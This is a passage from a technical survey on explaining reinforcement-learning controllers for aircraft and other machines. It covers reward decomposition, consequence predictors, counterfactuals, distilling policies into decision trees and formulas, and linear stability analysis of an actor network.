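$$Q_c(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r_c + \gamma\,Q_c\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

All the parts use the same action, as in drQ. They can also share most of one network, which should avoid much of Lemos's extra training time. In 2022, James MacGlashan and colleagues published a decomposed version of SAC, called SAC-D, that performed about as well as the original. SAC-D treats SAC's bonus for varied actions as one more part of the reward.

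When SAC's two critics estimate tracking and comfort separately, the algorithm should take both estimates from the critic with the lower total. Suppose one critic estimates −3 for tracking and −1 for comfort, and the other estimates −1 and −4. Their totals are −4 and −5, so the algorithm should use the second critic's estimates. Taking the lower estimate for each part would give −3 and −4, a total of −7 that neither critic predicted.

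Continuous commands also make it harder to choose an alternative for comparison. Near the best command the total value is almost flat, so a slightly different elevator angle has almost the same value. An engineer can compare the command with one that people care about, such as the conventional autopilot's command in the same state. Another option is to show the slopes. At the best command, unless it lies at a limit, they cancel:

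$$\sum_c \frac{\partial Q_c}{\partial a} = 0$$

If one more degree of nose-down elevator would improve tracking at a rate of 0.8 and worsen comfort at the same rate, the command balances tracking against comfort.

IDHP could use a similar split. Its critic outputs slopes of the value function, and its learning rule is linear in the reward, so each part of the reward could have its own slopes $\lambda_c$. The following product would then show how each part acts on each control surface:

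$$\left[\frac{\partial r_c}{\partial s_{t+1}} + \gamma\,\lambda_c(s_{t+1})\right] G$$

This split could help test van Zijl's suggestion that adapting to the damaged aileron also changed the rudder's response, through the hidden neurons that the two outputs share. An engineer could add up how much of the change in those neurons came through the aileron and how much through the rudder.

### Learning the consequences afterwards

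Manufacturers may not want to retrain a controller just to explain it. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, left the controller unchanged and trained a separate network to predict the parts of its future reward. Their method works for any fixed policy, including one with continuous commands:

1. Run the controller in a simulator and record each part of the reward. In some runs, replace the first action with a different one, so that the data also cover actions the controller would not choose.
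2. For each starting state and action, add up the discounted future rewards of each type.
3. Train a network to predict these sums from the state and the action. Reusing the controller's internal representation of the state makes this easier.

CrystalBox was tested on two internet controllers. One selects the quality of a video stream, and the other, which has continuous actions, adjusts how fast a sender transmits data. On network recordings not used in training, CrystalBox predicted every part of the reward more accurately than two methods that average over simulated futures, both for the controller's own actions and for alternatives. A prediction took less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 milliseconds for the other methods.

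Expected consequences can be more useful than attributions. In one example, the video controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another that looked very similar. LIME attributed both choices to much the same inputs, mainly recent download times, segment sizes and the amount of video in the buffer. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would cause the video to stall in the first state but not in the second.

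Patel and colleagues also used the predictions to adjust a reward. One controller kept lowering the video quality when conditions seemed good, and the predicted stalling penalty was usually the main reason. Reducing that penalty's weight from 100 to 25 or 10 made these drops less frequent.

Training the predictor together with the controller did not work well. Giving the predictor more weight made the controller worse without improving the predictions, and giving the controller more weight made the predictions worse. Patel and colleagues suspect that the returns were too noisy to learn while the policy was still changing. The same problem would affect IDHP, whose policy never stops changing.

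For an aircraft, a simulator can often replace the predictor. An engineer can start two simulations from the same state, apply a different first command in each, and then let the controller take over. With Neumark's discount factor, a few seconds of simulated flight are enough. The engineer still has to make assumptions about gusts and the pilot's later requests, as Patel and colleagues did about network traffic. A learned predictor is more useful when an explanation is needed during flight.

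### What air-combat agents expect to gain

Air combat is a natural application because its rewards correspond to terms that pilots already use. *Explainability of AI-Driven Air Combat Agent* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2023) gives two short examples of debugging with decomposed rewards. A longer study, *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2024), used a simplified two-dimensional dogfight. The agent chose among nine combinations of speed and heading changes. It earned rewards for pointing at the opponent, being behind it and keeping a suitable distance, weighted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

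The 2024 study divided the possible positions into offensive, defensive, neutral and head-on regions, and calculated how much each reward contributed to the expected total in every region. Mirror-image positions should give the same contributions, since a target on the left is no harder to attack than one on the right. But they differed, so the agent had not learned the symmetry.

The contributions of individual rewards to the total value had indicated a weakness in the agent, and simulations then showed a concrete failure. The agent closed in on its target from one neutral starting position but stayed far away from the mirror-image one. Twenty seconds into the second run, slowing down had the highest total value, mostly because of the reward for being behind the target. The distance reward alone would have led the agent to speed up.

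But the contributions don't show which reward determined the action. Suppose the expected rewards for pointing and for being behind are 10 and 6 if the agent turns left, and 10 and 5 if it turns right. Pointing makes up 62.5 percent of the left turn's total, so it would be "dominant" in the 2024 study's terms, but the agent turns left only because the reward for being behind is higher for that turn. Reward difference explanations avoid this mistake because rewards that are equal for both actions cancel.

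Combat simulators increasingly make such analyses easier. *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator of combat beyond visual range, lets developers inspect more than ten reward terms separately. These terms cover only rewards already earned, so developers would still have to estimate future rewards, through learning or simulation, to explain a choice. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts several explanation methods to teams of agents, where an action's consequences also depend on what teammates do.

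### Using the critic's attributions in training

The critic's estimate can also be divided among its inputs with Shapley values. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, feed the result back into training. Their actor is not a neural network. It stores a set of past states and bases each command on how similar the present state $s$ is to each stored state $s_j$:

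$$\kappa(s,s_j) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i \phi_i\,(s_i - s_{j,i})^2\Big)$$

The weight $\phi_i$ comes from input $i$'s Shapley value for the critic's estimate, so differences in inputs that contribute more to the predicted return get more weight. The critic does not use these weights, so an error in the attributions can't directly affect the estimates they were computed from.

The table shows average returns, where higher is better. For each of the first two tasks, it gives the result for the better of the method's two variants. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it gives the approximate level that all the kernel-based methods reached.

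| Task | With attributions | Same design without them | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −140 | −719 | −161 |
| Two-legged walker | 279 | 264 | 314 |
| Ant | 950 to 980 | 950 to 980 | 3,764 |

The attributions made a large difference on the pendulum, a small one on the walker and almost none on the ant. The method also tolerated noise well, scoring about 273 on the walker with the most measurement noise tested, compared with 252 for SAC. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel-based design scales poorly to tasks with many inputs.

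The weights are easy to read, but an input that matters to the predicted return may not matter to the command. The actor also remains complicated, since it can store up to 384 states for the pendulum and 4,096 for the ant. The performance gain on the pendulum is good evidence that the weights help learning there, but it doesn't show that they explain individual commands.

### Whether the critic explains the command

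In Lemos's comfort error at 12 seconds, the comfort values predicted the future incorrectly but still explained the agent's action, because the agent used them to choose it. An inaccurate value can therefore be a faithful explanation of a value-based agent's choice. But an actor produces its command without using the critic's values, so those values might be inaccurate and also fail to explain the choice.

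Errors in value matter more when explaining an action than in training. An error that is the same for both commands cancels, as it does when the actor learns, but the remaining differences may be tiny. If a controller acts 100 times a second, it can correct an unusual command a hundredth of a second later, so the two returns will be nearly equal. Errors in the parts of a value can also cancel in the total. If a critic overestimates a command's tracking advantage by 2 and underestimates its comfort advantage by 2, the total is correct and training may go well, but the explanation is wrong. Paired simulations can expose such errors, especially if the engineer holds the alternative command for about half a second to make its effects visible.

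The actor may also fail to choose the command with the highest value. Suppose the critic's value for an elevator command $a$, in degrees, is

$$Q(s,a) = -(a-2)^2$$

and the actor commands 1.5 degrees. The critic's value is 0.25 higher at 2 degrees, so no list of advantages can explain why the actor did not command 2. The actor might have too few neurons to match the critic everywhere, or its training might have stopped too early. An engineer can check by sweeping through the possible commands and comparing the critic's peak with the actor's output. A reward difference explanation with a negative total is a warning that the critic does not account for the command.

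SAC creates some mismatch between training and flight. The actor is rewarded for keeping its commands varied during training, so it may learn to stay well away from a limit that a random variation could cross. It would keep that margin in flight, even though its commands no longer vary randomly. The critic's values also include the effects of random variation in future commands, much as drSARSA's values describe an exploring agent. PPO's critic usually estimates only $V$, so it can't compare two commands in the same state.

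Manufacturers usually leave the critic off the aircraft, and an investigator may not be able to obtain it. CrystalBox can supply new estimates for a frozen actor, but they come from a new network that played no part in training the actor. The estimates can support the claim that a command leads to less stalling, but not that the controller chose the command because it expected less stalling. Patel and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe the predictions as the controller's own view of the future.

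The first statement is often enough for a certifier, because the consequences determine whether the command is acceptable. A designer who wants to know how the actor learned an unwanted behavior should keep the original critic, preferably with copies from several stages of training. If the critic predicted a benefit that never appears in simulation, that error may have trained the actor to behave this way.

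### What would have changed the command

A counterfactual explanation describes a different situation in which the controller would have acted differently. For example, "the elevator would have moved a degree further if the pilot had requested a lower pitch rate." The usual method searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen command $u'$:

$$\min_{s'} \; \lVert s'-s\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(s') = u'$$

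For a linear controller with gains $k$, the answer is

$$s' - s = \frac{u'-u}{\lVert k\rVert^2}\,k$$

The average elevator law that van Zijl recovered is a convenient example. To get one more degree of elevator, the smallest change depends on whether the pitch-rate error or the pilot's request counts as an input:

| Inputs used to measure the change | Change in pitch rate | Change in request |
|---|---|---|
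| Pitch rate and error | −0.55 deg/s | −1.55 deg/s |
| Pitch rate and request | +0.49 deg/s | −1.08 deg/s |

Both answers also change the angle of attack and the pitch angle by at most 0.2 degrees. The pitch rate falls in one answer and rises in the other, although the controller is the same. As with attribution, the engineer has to decide which quantities can really vary separately.

The alternative state may also be impossible to reach or sustain. Changing only the angle of attack would require reducing it by 7.3 degrees. That angle stayed near 5 degrees on van Zijl's mission, so it would have to fall to about −2 degrees while the pitch angle stayed the same. The wings would then produce far too little lift for steady flight. In 2021, Matthew Olson and colleagues used a neural network to generate altered Atari screens on which an agent would choose another action, but the game may be unable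 to produce a screen that looks realistic. Jasmina Gajcin and Ivana Dusparic later proposed judging alternative states partly by how easily the agent can reach them through its actions, since two states can look similar but be many steps apart.

For continuous control, it is often better to change an earlier event and simulate the result. In 2025, Shuyang Dong, Shangtong Zhang and Lu Feng searched for small changes to a whole sequence of actions that would lead to a better outcome. They tested this on simulated insulin dosing and a lunar lander. The simulator produces every state along the way, so the alternatives are reachable to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Their method shows how a controller could have done better, but not what would have made the existing controller act differently.

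An engineer can answer that second question by keeping the controller and changing the pilot's request, a gust, or a fault a few seconds before the command. Lemos's two flights happen to form such a pair, since they were identical until the requests diverged at 15 seconds. The pull-up in the second flight therefore came from the different request and its effects on the aircraft. The mirror-image dogfights are another example and revealed a weakness that a search for the nearest alternative state would probably have missed.

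### Choosing which moments to show

A controller that acts 100 times a second makes 360,000 decisions an hour, so someone has to choose which ones to explain. In 2018, Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced HIGHLIGHTS, which makes a short video of an agent's most important moments. It scores each state by how much the choice of action matters:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The program keeps the states with the highest scores and adds a few seconds before and after each. If the best and worst actions have values of −2 and −30, the state scores 28 and is likely to appear. If they have values of −20 and −21, it scores only 1, even though the aircraft is in a worse position, because no action would make much difference.

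With a continuous elevator command, the lowest value usually belongs to an extreme deflection that the actor rarely produced late in training. The critic has little data there, so its estimate may be badly wrong and the score may reflect that error. Limiting the comparison to commands that were common in training helps. Simulating a few alternatives for half a second each also helps, but the simulations take too long to run at every step of a long flight.

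Saldiran and colleagues criticise such summaries as anecdotal because they include only situations that occurred in the recorded runs. The critic may also fail to flag important moments in those recordings. For example, a critic trained only on engagements that ended at interception could not have reliably scored the small interceptor's sharp turn afterward. An engineer looking for unexpected behavior should therefore also select moments by measured signs, such as large tracking errors, rapid elevator movements and states far from the training data.

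## Replacing the network with a policy people can read

Most of the methods so far leave the network in control and explain it from outside. Engineers can instead replace it with a policy people can read, such as a small decision tree or a short formula. This policy may be copied from a trained actor or learned directly on the task. Because the policy is its own explanation, the explanation always matches the controller. But a copy that matches the network almost perfectly can still perform badly, and the trees that handle complicated machines well are usually too large to understand.

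### Rudin's argument

The best-known case for readable models is the one made by Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A separate explanation can't match a black box everywhere. If it did, nobody would need the black box.
2. Users can't tell when the explanation is wrong. If it agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, one explanation in ten is false, and nobody knows which.
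3. When the inputs are measurements with clear meanings, a readable model often performs about as well as a black box.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use the readable model wherever one performs as well.

Rudin's evidence for the claim about performance comes mostly from prediction tasks. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict re-arrest, uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Interpretable results helped more, because they led the team to errors in its data. Rudin therefore calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off.

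An explanation based on a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network, must be partly wrong. Other explanations can be exact. For example, a proof that a larger pitch-rate error always moves the elevator in the same direction is exact, though it covers only one property of an actor.

The claim about performance is harder to apply to control. A wrong elevator command changes the aircraft's next state, whereas a wrong prediction about one defendant doesn't change the next defendant's file. A controller must also output continuous commands, often several at once. In Rudin's favor, readable models do best on inputs like the handful of physical measurements a flight controller receives, and gain schedules already control most passenger aircraft.

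But a fair comparison needs a good readable controller. Neumark's network easily beat a PID controller, but that controller had been tuned without the elevator's speed limit. Rudin similarly criticizes researchers who compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Rudin admits that good readable models take more expertise and computing to build, but argues that a flawed model costs more.

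Rudin proposes a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good readable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well readable models perform. The weaker rule would suit aviation, since a manufacturer applying for approval of a neural actor could submit results for its best gain schedule on the same tests. Neither rule settles whether to replace an IDHP actor, because the main advantage of IDHP is that it keeps learning, and a tree copied from the actor before takeoff would not.

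### How a near-perfect copy can fail

The obvious way to get a readable policy is to record what the actor does and fit a tree to the record. A machine with one state variable is enough to show the danger. Let $x$ be its deviation from the target, and suppose that it drifts away when left alone:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.02\,x_t + u_t$$

The network commands $u = -0.05\,x$, which shrinks the deviation $x$ by 3 percent at each step. In the recorded flights, the deviation never exceeds 0.001. Distinguishing between such small commands barely improves a tree's fit to this record, so the tree might output 0 whenever $x$ is between −0.1 and 0.1. On the recorded states, its output would differ from the network's by at most 0.00005.

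When the tree takes control, the deviation grows by 2 percent per step, from 0.001 to 0.1 in 233 steps, or 2.3 seconds at 100 steps per second. The record contained no sign of this growth because the network had always kept the deviation smaller.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how fast such errors can add up. Suppose a copy picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1. A mistake at step $t$ can spoil all the remaining $T-t$ steps, so the expected extra cost is about

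$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t) \approx \frac{\epsilon\,T^2}{2}$$

The bound in the paper is $T^2\epsilon$, and some problems do show this quadratic growth. A one-minute flight at 100 steps per second has $T = 6{,}000$ steps. With 99.9 percent agreement, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and the bound is 36,000. The total penalty for the flight can't exceed 6,000, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

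1. Let the expert control the machine, and record the states and its actions.
2. Train a copy on the record.
3. Let the copy control the machine. In every state it reaches, record what the expert would have done.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new copy, and repeat. Keep the copy that does best in validation.

In the example above, the tree's first flight would drift to $x = 0.05$, where the network would have commanded −0.0025. Training the next tree on such examples makes it correct the drift. A trained actor suits this procedure better than a human pilot does, because it can label millions of simulated states without tiring.

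With corrected data, the extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now measured on the states that the copies visit. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 10, the bound for the one-minute flight falls to 60. But if one mistake can cause a crash, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the correction doesn't improve the guarantee.

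These formulas count wrong actions, which makes little sense for an elevator, since a tree will almost never output exactly the network's angle. Continuous commands are also harder to copy. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a copy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine would settle down without any commands, because a slightly wrong feedback law can destabilise it. On a simulated system built to be hard to copy, random commands, and even no commands, led to smaller errors than any of the learned copies.

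The theorem applies when the learner has only a fixed record and can't consult the expert or try out the machine. For stable machines, it covers smooth copies without elaborate randomness, so a tree with abrupt steps technically falls outside it. It covers every kind of copy if the machine may be unstable, as many fighter aircraft are by design. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain copying works if the expert's recorded states are spread widely enough. An engineer who can't run DAgger should therefore at least disturb the aircraft while recording.

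### Copying the decisions that matter

A small tree can't reproduce everything a network does, so it helps to know which decisions the tree has to get right. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, illustrate this with a corridor-like task. The expert walks left and takes a side exit just before the end, which earns the full reward. Walking to the right-hand end earns slightly less. A copy that always walks left agrees with the expert in every state but one, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. A copy that always walks right earns nearly the full reward, although it disagrees with the expert almost everywhere.

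Their algorithm, VIPER, follows DAgger but trains each tree on a weighted sample of the data. The weight of a state is the most the agent could lose there by choosing badly:

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

For an agent that always picks the action with the highest value, this score is the same one HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose video clips. If the actor has no $Q$ function, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. That works for a stochastic actor but not for a deterministic one, which has no such probabilities.

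| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong, from positions and speeds | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The weighting makes the decision tree much smaller. To score 20 in Atari Pong, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed only 127. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score.

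The perfect score on cart-pole reflects how easy the task is more than how capable trees are. A tree with three nodes, which makes a single test and chooses between two pushes, was enough to achieve it. In a second version of the task, both the tree and the network scored perfectly but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. To get a tree they could prove stable, Bastani and colleagues had to copy a conventional optimal controller instead.

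Simplified Pong is a better example of why readable policies are useful. An automatic check found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not lose from that position, so the copying had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues saw that the tree was making a clearly bad move in one region and added a node at the top to override it, a precise edit that nobody could have made to the network. The check then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

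These results date from 2018. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that other trees can offer a better compromise between size and performance than VIPER's.

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, pursue the same idea with a fixed record and a linear policy. Their method, EXPLAIN, rewards the copy for choosing actions with a high advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and penalises it for departing from the expert $\pi_E$:

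$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,A(s,a)\Big] \;-\; \eta\sum_{s,a}\big(\pi_\theta(a|s)-\pi_E(a|s)\big)^2$$

On an inverted pendulum with 100 possible actions, adding the advantage term gave a higher average return than copying alone, and the results varied less. However, the test favored the method because Dispoto and colleagues made several actions produce the same force, and copying alone penalizes a policy for choosing a different action with the same effect. In a task with 50 actions, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, copying alone was enough.

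They also copied a share-trading agent into a linear policy that amounted to one rule: buy when buy orders outweigh sell orders, and otherwise sell short. It made a profit in a market without transaction costs. This is the most readable result in the paper, but none of the experts had an actor, since the trading agent consisted of decision trees and the expert in the other tasks was a deep Q-network. With an actor-critic controller, the advantages would have to come from the critic and would include its errors.

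EXPLAIN's performance guarantee is weak. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it guarantees nothing once the two policies' action probabilities differ by a total of about 1.4 percentage points in any state. The "linear" policy has a separate set of weights for every action, so it needs 150 numbers to handle the car's 2 inputs and 50 actions. A linear law that output the force directly would need only 3. Dispoto and colleagues leave continuous commands to future work.

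### A docking network and its model trees

A linear model tree can represent continuous commands with fewer regions than an ordinary tree. Both divide the states into regions with simple tests, but each region of a linear model tree has a linear control law instead of a constant. This resembles a gain schedule whose regions an algorithm has chosen. The algorithm starts with a single region and tries many thresholds on each input. It fits linear laws to both sides of each threshold, keeps the split that reduces the error most, and repeats this until the tree reaches a set size. Because it takes the best split at each step, it can miss one that would be good only after a poor one.

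Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology tested such trees on a simulated ship docking in Trondheim harbor. The actor, trained with PPO, has about 165,600 weights. Its nine inputs include the distances to the berth and to the nearest obstacle, and its five outputs set the force and direction of the thrusters. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) presents the first tree. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) describes smaller and more accurate trees, built by having the algorithm consider the inputs in a fixed order, with position relative to the berth first, then obstacles, then speeds.

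| Tree | Regions | Average error, as a share of each command's range |
|---|---|---|
| First tree | 681 | 7.6 to 9.3% |
| Later tree, inputs in any order | 467 | 3.8 to 7.8% |
| Later tree, ordered inputs | 100 | 1.8 to 2.7% |
| Later tree, ordered inputs | 312 | 1.3 to 2.2% |

Knowing which inputs belong together helped, since the tree with 100 regions was more accurate than the one with 467. But small errors in the commands did not guarantee a safe docking. On one route close to the harbor walls, the network docked but all three later trees hit the limits. On another difficult route, both trees with ordered inputs completed the maneuver according to the text, but the figure caption marks their runs as failures.

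The first tree had much larger errors, yet over 1,000 random starts it failed only about 3 percent more often than the network. One likely reason is that Gjærum and colleagues let it steer the ship during training and collected more examples from the runs that went wrong, much as DAgger does. For the later trees, they used only runs steered by the network. The later study gives no overall failure rate, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

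In both studies, the network steers and the tree runs alongside it to explain its commands. The importance of input $i$ is its term in the current region's linear law, divided by the sizes of all the terms:

$$I_i = \frac{w_i\,x_i}{\sum_j |w_j\,x_j|}$$

The tree produces attributions much faster than SHAP and can work in real time. It also avoids the artificial combinations of inputs that SHAP and LIME feed to the network. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas, 2021) applied SHAP, LIME and a tree to the same actor. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, which studied a related task, found that the tree's attributions looked comparable to SHAP's. This is mildly reassuring, although SHAP measures each input from its average and the tree measures it from zero, so their attributions should differ when an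 input's average is far from zero.

The formula ignores the tests that led to the region. Suppose a tree reverses the thrusters at full power whenever an obstacle is within 10 metres. The command in that region is constant, so every term is zero and the formula attributes nothing to the obstacle, although it alone triggered the command. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Listing the tests along with the attributions would solve most of it.

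### A surrogate and a replacement need different tests

Gjærum and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently accurate tree could replace the network, and its explanations would then be correct by construction. But a tree that is good at replacing a network can be bad at explaining it, and vice versa. In the corridor task, the copy that always walks right would be a decent replacement for the expert but an almost entirely wrong explanation of it.

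A surrogate has to match the network in the states the network visits, including its mistakes. If the ship is about to hit the quay, the operator needs to know why the network is steering that way, and a tree that steers better can't explain that. Gjærum and colleagues found that their first tree differed most from the network in runs where the network failed, which are the runs an investigator would most want to use the tree for. They suggest alerting the operator when the two disagree by a large amount. That could work, but the alarm would also sound when only the tree is wrong.

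A replacement only has to control the machine well, so engineers should judge it by how well it flies, not by how closely it agrees with the network. It also needs training data from the states it visits itself. DAgger and VIPER collect such data, so they are better suited to building replacements. An engineer who wants to use their trees as surrogates should measure the agreement again on flights controlled by the network.

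A surrogate can also imitate the critic. Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, fitted model trees to an agent's $Q$ values and found that removing branches after training brought the trees' predictions closer to the agent's. Such a tree might help a designer find where a critic predicts poor outcomes, but it can't replace the actor unless someone adds a way to choose commands from the values.

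### Programs, formulas and fuzzy rules

Trees are the most common surrogates, but Saulières also lists programs, equations, rules and graphs among 88 works on readable policies. In 54 of them the readable policy learns the task directly, and in 34 it imitates another policy.

A programmatic policy is a short piece of code. In 2018, Abhinav Verma and colleagues introduced programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL) and tested it on a car-racing simulator. The engineer first writes a template, such as "if this condition holds, use a PID controller with these gains; otherwise use one with those gains". A search algorithm then fills in the condition and the gains, using a trained network as a guide and collecting corrected data as DAgger does. The programs drove more smoothly than the network and performed better on unfamiliar tracks. The template keeps the program readable but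 limits the search to strategies the engineer thought of. Bastani and colleagues point out that networks outperformed these programs even on cart-pole.

Symbolic regression searches for a formula. The algorithm combines inputs and constants with operations such as addition, multiplication and sine, tests the results, and builds new candidates from the best ones. To keep the formula short, it can minimise a sum that Rudin uses for rule lists and trees:

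$$\min_f\;\big[\text{error}(f) + \lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)\big]$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra term has to reduce the error by at least 1 percentage point to be worth including.

Daniel Hein and colleagues showed that the choice of error matters a great deal. They compared formulas fitted to the commands of an existing policy with formulas selected by simulating how well each one controlled the machine. The second approach gave much better controllers, as expected from the corridor task. In 2021, Mikel Landajuela and colleagues trained a network to propose formulas and rewarded it when they performed well. Across eight standard control tasks, the formulas had a better average rank than seven deep reinforcement-learning algorithms. This is some of the strongest evidence for Rudin's view in continuous control, although benchmark tasks are much simpler than controlling an aircraft with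 a damaged surface.

Fuzzy rules express a policy in words such as "if the error is large, pull up hard". A state can satisfy a rule partly, and the command is the average of the rules' commands $u_i$, weighted by how well the state fits each rule:

$$u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i(s)\,u_i}{\sum_i \mu_i(s)}$$

If an error counts as 25 percent "small" and 75 percent "large", and the rules for small and large errors command 1 and 4 degrees, the elevator moves 3.25 degrees. An ordinary tree would jump from 1 to 4 degrees at some threshold, and sensor noise near that threshold could make the elevator switch back and forth. The main weakness of fuzzy rules is their number. With three words for each of nine inputs, a complete set has $3^9 = 19{,}683$ rules, so the method needs either few inputs or an algorithm that selects the important rules.

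### Training a tree without a network to copy

Training a tree directly on the task would avoid having to train a network first and then copy it. But actor-critic training adjusts the policy in many small steps, each following a gradient. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that ordinary trees can't learn this way because moving a threshold slightly usually changes no decisions, so the gradient carries no information. Older methods therefore rebuilt the tree from scratch as the policy improved. When Bastani and colleagues tried one of these methods on cart-pole, it had reached only about half the maximum reward after 200,000 attempts.

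A differentiable tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a gradual one. The state goes down one branch with weight

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(w\cdot s - c)}}$$

and down the other with weight $1-p$. All the branches contribute to the command, so gradient descent can adjust $w$ and $c$. After training, the engineer turns the gradual tests back into sharp ones, and the policy may get worse because it never trained with sharp tests. In 2025, Sascha Marton and colleagues avoided the conversion with SYMPOL, which keeps sharp tests on single inputs throughout PPO training. Only the actor is a tree, while the critic remains a neural network. This is a sensible division for a controller, since the critic doesn't have to be on board.

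Another drawback of gradual tests is that the sum $w\cdot s$ usually mixes all the inputs. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, consider such rules far harder to read than tests on one input. They used a tree with single-input tests as the reward for an agent flying a simulated fast jet. They fitted the tree to comparisons between pairs of flights, and it trained agents about as well as a neural reward model did. The comparisons came from formulas standing in for pilots, so nobody yet knows how well the method would capture real pilots' preferences. The agent's policy was still unreadable, but a designer could inspect the reward it was trained to maximize.

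### When a tree stops being readable

Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. By that standard, the cart-pole tree is readable and nearly everything else in this section is too large. Gjærum and colleagues also say their own trees are too large. Their tree with 100 regions has five linear laws in each region and about 4,500 coefficients in total, almost as many as the Citation's attitude actor has weights.

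Those coefficients are still easier to use than the weights, because only 45 of them apply at a time and each is an ordinary gain. Similarly, a tree with 769 nodes has 385 endpoints, but an investigator can trace any one command through perhaps ten or fifteen tests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such trees explainable but not interpretable, since people can't work through a deep tree by themselves. The distinction matters less to an investigator, who has to explain one command, than to a designer, who wants to understand the whole strategy. A certifier may accept a large tree even if nobody can read it, because a computer can check every endpoint.

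A tree's node count can also make its policy look more complicated than it is. For example, to stay within 0.05 degrees of the law $u = 0.75\,e$ for errors between −5 and 5 degrees per second, a tree with constant commands needs 75 endpoints, while a model tree needs one. Some of the half-cheetah tree's 9,757 nodes probably approximate slopes in this way. A formula, by contrast, can look simpler than it is. Van Zijl's actor fits on one line, but its 50 weights are still hard to interpret.

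A better test than counting is to ask engineers to predict the command for a new state, or the effect of changing one threshold. Gjærum and colleagues designed separate displays for developers and ship operators but did not test them on either group.

For the Citation, a simple linear law is a better starting point than a large tree. Van Zijl's averaged linear law, which has four gains for the elevator, already kept the aircraft stable throughout the mission but left a lasting error in pitch rate. An engineer could add an integral term, as in a PID controller, or a second law for low speed, and check whether each addition improves the flights. If a handful of laws matched the neural actor in normal flight and with damaged surfaces, Rudin's argument would apply in full, and there would be no reason to keep the network on board.

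## Reading the network as a set of local control laws

An engineer can derive a few linear laws for the Citation from the actor's weights, without guessing them or fitting them to recorded flights. Differentiating the network gives a table of gains that shows how the actor's command responds to a small change in each measurement. Control engineers have well-established tests for such tables. But the gains hold only near the state where the engineer computes them, and they reveal little about what a larger network has learned. To find that out, researchers study the values that the neurons compute between input and output.

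### From weights to a stability test

Let $\delta s$ be a small deviation from a steady condition, such as level flight at a fixed speed. The actor's response is approximately

$$\delta a_t = K\,\delta s_t, \qquad K = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}$$

The matrix $K$ has one row for each control surface and one column for each state variable. $F$ and $G$ again describe how the aircraft's motion and its control surfaces affect the next step, so

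$$\delta s_{t+1} = (F + GK)\,\delta s_t$$

Some patterns of deviation keep their shape and only grow or shrink at each step, by a fixed factor called an eigenvalue. A complex eigenvalue means an oscillation. If all the eigenvalues of $F+GK$ have magnitude below 1, every small deviation dies out. At 100 steps per second, a deviation with eigenvalue 0.98 halves in about a third of a second.

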